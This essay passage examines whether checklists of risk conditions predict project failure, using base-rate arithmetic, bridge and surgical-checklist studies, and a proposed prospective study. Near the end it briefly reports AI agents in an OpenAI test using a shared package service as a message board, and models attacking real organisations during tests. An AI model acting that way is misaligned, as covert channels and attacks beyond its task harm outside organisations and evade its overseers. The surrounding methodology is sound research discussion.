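A checklist that predicts failure in one kind of project may not predict it in another. *Cross-project Defect Prediction* (Zimmermann et al., 2009) tested whether a model that had learned to find faulty components in one software program could find them in another. This worked in only 21 of the 622 pairings tested. An assessor should therefore be cautious about applying weights from spacecraft to bridges, or from bridges to AI agents.

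### What a modestly accurate list is worth

No study has established how accurate a list of the six conditions is, but even a quite inaccurate list could be useful. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 projects fail unexpectedly, and a list flags 80 per cent of the projects that will fail and 30 per cent of those that won't.

| | Fail | Succeed | Total | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 285 | 325 | 12% |
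| Not flagged | 10 | 665 | 675 | 1.5% |
| All projects | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

A flagged project is about eight times as likely to fail as an unflagged one, but 88 per cent of flagged projects still succeed. An assessor who cancelled all 325 flagged projects would prevent 40 failures but also stop 285 projects that would have succeeded. Assessors can therefore use the checklist to rank projects, but a flag alone does not justify cancelling one.

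The ranking helps most when a company has a limited budget for reviews. Suppose an extra review costs £20,000 per project and prevents a quarter of the failures it targets. Reviewing the flagged projects costs £6.5 million and prevents 10 failures, or £650,000 per failure prevented. Reviewing the others costs £13.5 million and prevents 2.5, or £5.4 million per failure prevented. If a failure costs £1 million, only the flagged projects are worth reviewing.

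A flag is more likely to be a false alarm when failures are rare. If only 1 project in 1,000 fails, the same list will flag about 300 of every 1,000 projects, and fewer than 0.3 per cent of those flagged will fail. An assessor of very safe systems will therefore raise hundreds of false alarms for every correct warning. This may still be worthwhile if a failure would kill many people and the extra review is cheap.

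### Objections to such lists

Almost every ambitious project involves something new, a complex system and a deadline, so a checklist of these conditions may only identify ambitious projects. If it flagged 95 per cent of the failures and 90 per cent of the successes, 5.3 per cent of flagged projects would fail, compared with 5 per cent of all projects. The remedy is to compare projects of the same kind and record how strong each condition is, not just whether it is present. *Complexity and Novelty as Relative Measures of Cost, Risk and Uncertainty* takes a similar approach to early designs for space missions, arguing that nobody can calculate meaningful absolute values at that stage but that relative values are enough to choose designs for closer study.

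Even then, the weight given to each condition matters. Blockley contrasts the Tay Bridge with the Menai Bridge in Wales, which Thomas Telford had built about 50 years earlier. Telford used a novel form and uncertain materials, with hardly any theory. He was meticulous about every detail, and when the bridge vibrated after opening, he dealt with it. Thomas Bouch had adequate methods of calculation for the Tay Bridge, but he was short of money and much less careful. A checklist that counted mainly novelty would have flagged the Menai Bridge instead of the Tay Bridge.

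Teams may also learn how to get a good score. *The development of a structure for the design of hazard audits* (Dester, 1992), a thesis that Blockley supervised, discusses a commercial audit that rates companies in twenty areas of safety management. A study of 173 organisations that had used the audit reported fewer and less severe accidents, but also too much paperwork. The audit's producer paid for the study. A firm can improve some of its ratings by writing better documents, so outsiders should do the scoring and rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a launch the team postponed.

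Even with an honest team, a warning may make people careful enough to prevent the failure, and it will then look like a false alarm. Blockley noticed this too. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping the scores secret until the outcome is known, but it would be wrong to hide a serious danger from the people who might be hurt. They could instead withhold scores only from randomly chosen teams whose projects have low stakes, and alert everyone to any specific hazard they find.

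The objection that a list built from old failures will miss new kinds is harder to answer. More than half of Blockley's accidents involved temporary supports, box girders, brittle steel or a type of cement that loses strength in warm, damp conditions. A list of those dangers would be little help with a chatbot. The six conditions are more general, and a question about shared services applies to both a power station and a test of AI agents. Because they are general, though, they might have led an assessor to examine the package service in OpenAI's test but not to predict that agents would use it as a message board. The list would also miss any cause of failure unrelated to the six conditions, and the only protection against this is to examine the failures of projects that scored well.

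### Why surgical checklists are different

People who defend checklists often point to surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a list of 19 checks for operating theatres. Staff confirm the patient's identity, make sure that any necessary antibiotics have been given, and count the sponges before the patient leaves. Each check makes sure that staff complete a step everyone already knows is important, and if a sponge is missing, the team can look for it at once. A checklist of conditions is less direct, because finding that a project is complex does not by itself fix anything.

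Results conflict even for surgical safety checklists. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patient outcomes at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same before-and-after comparison at 101 hospitals. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

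*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a study with a stronger design. Two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist to their surgical departments in random order, so the researchers could separate its effect from improvements that were happening anyway. The complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent.

The results may differ because staff in the smaller studies had more help using the list properly. Ontario's hospitals reported using it for almost every operation, but staff can complete a form without doing the checks. The Canadian patients also had fewer complications to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Since even a list of steps known to be useful can give such different results, a list of conditions that sounds sensible may still not predict failure.

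### A study that could settle the question

Researchers would need to choose a group of similar projects before any of them had run, and include every project in the group. At least two people from outside each project would score it against the checklist without seeing each other's scores. If their scores differed widely, the checklist would be too vague to use, whatever it predicted. The researchers would then deposit the scores, and the rule for combining them, with somebody who couldn't change them.

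They would also deposit each project's risk register. After a failure, people who hadn't seen the scores would check whether the failure's mechanism was in the register and what probability the team had given it. Without this step, the study would mix unexpected failures with known risks that came true.

The checklist should have to predict failure better than simpler measures do. Bearden's index might have been little better than the spacecraft's mass as a predictor, and a company's past failure rate may already give a decent forecast. Six scores and two days of interviews are worth the time only if they improve on that forecast.

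A study of 200 projects might be enough to show whether the list works at all. If 5 per cent failed, there would be ten failures, and a list as good as the one in the example would flag about eight of them. A useless list that flagged the same number of projects would flag eight or more of the failures by chance only about once in 350 tries. But ten failures are too few to show how much weight each condition deserves. At ten failures for each of the six conditions, the researchers would need 60 failures, which would take about 1,200 projects.

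Researchers could test the checklist on old projects, which would be quicker but give weaker evidence. They would collect documents written before each project's outcome, remove the names and dates, and mix projects that failed with a larger number that didn't. The cases would have to be obscure, because the people scoring them against the checklist would probably recognise Challenger. An AI model would be a poor scorer, since it may have read about the outcome during training.

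### What AI developers could contribute

AI developers are well placed to run the full study because they carry out many tests and releases a year and often learn within weeks that something has gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published reports of incidents in which their models attacked real organisations during tests. To find out whether the checklist predicts such failures, the companies would also have to list every comparable test that ended without an incident, and score all the tests against the checklist before they began. The outside evaluators that both companies have promised to let in could do the scoring.

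The companies would need to agree on what counts as an incident and keep to it, because widening the definition can make work appear to have become more dangerous. Dester reproduces British injury figures that show this effect. In 1986 a new reporting system widened the definition of a major injury at work. Between 1985 and 1986/87 the recorded rate of major injuries in manufacturing rose from 92 to 145 per 100,000 employees, while the rate of deaths fell slightly.

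A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a simple count would make the careful company look worse. OpenAI's improved monitors, for instance, found problems in old training records. The evaluators should therefore pick some of the apparently uneventful tests at random and search the records of those tests as thoroughly as they would after an attack.
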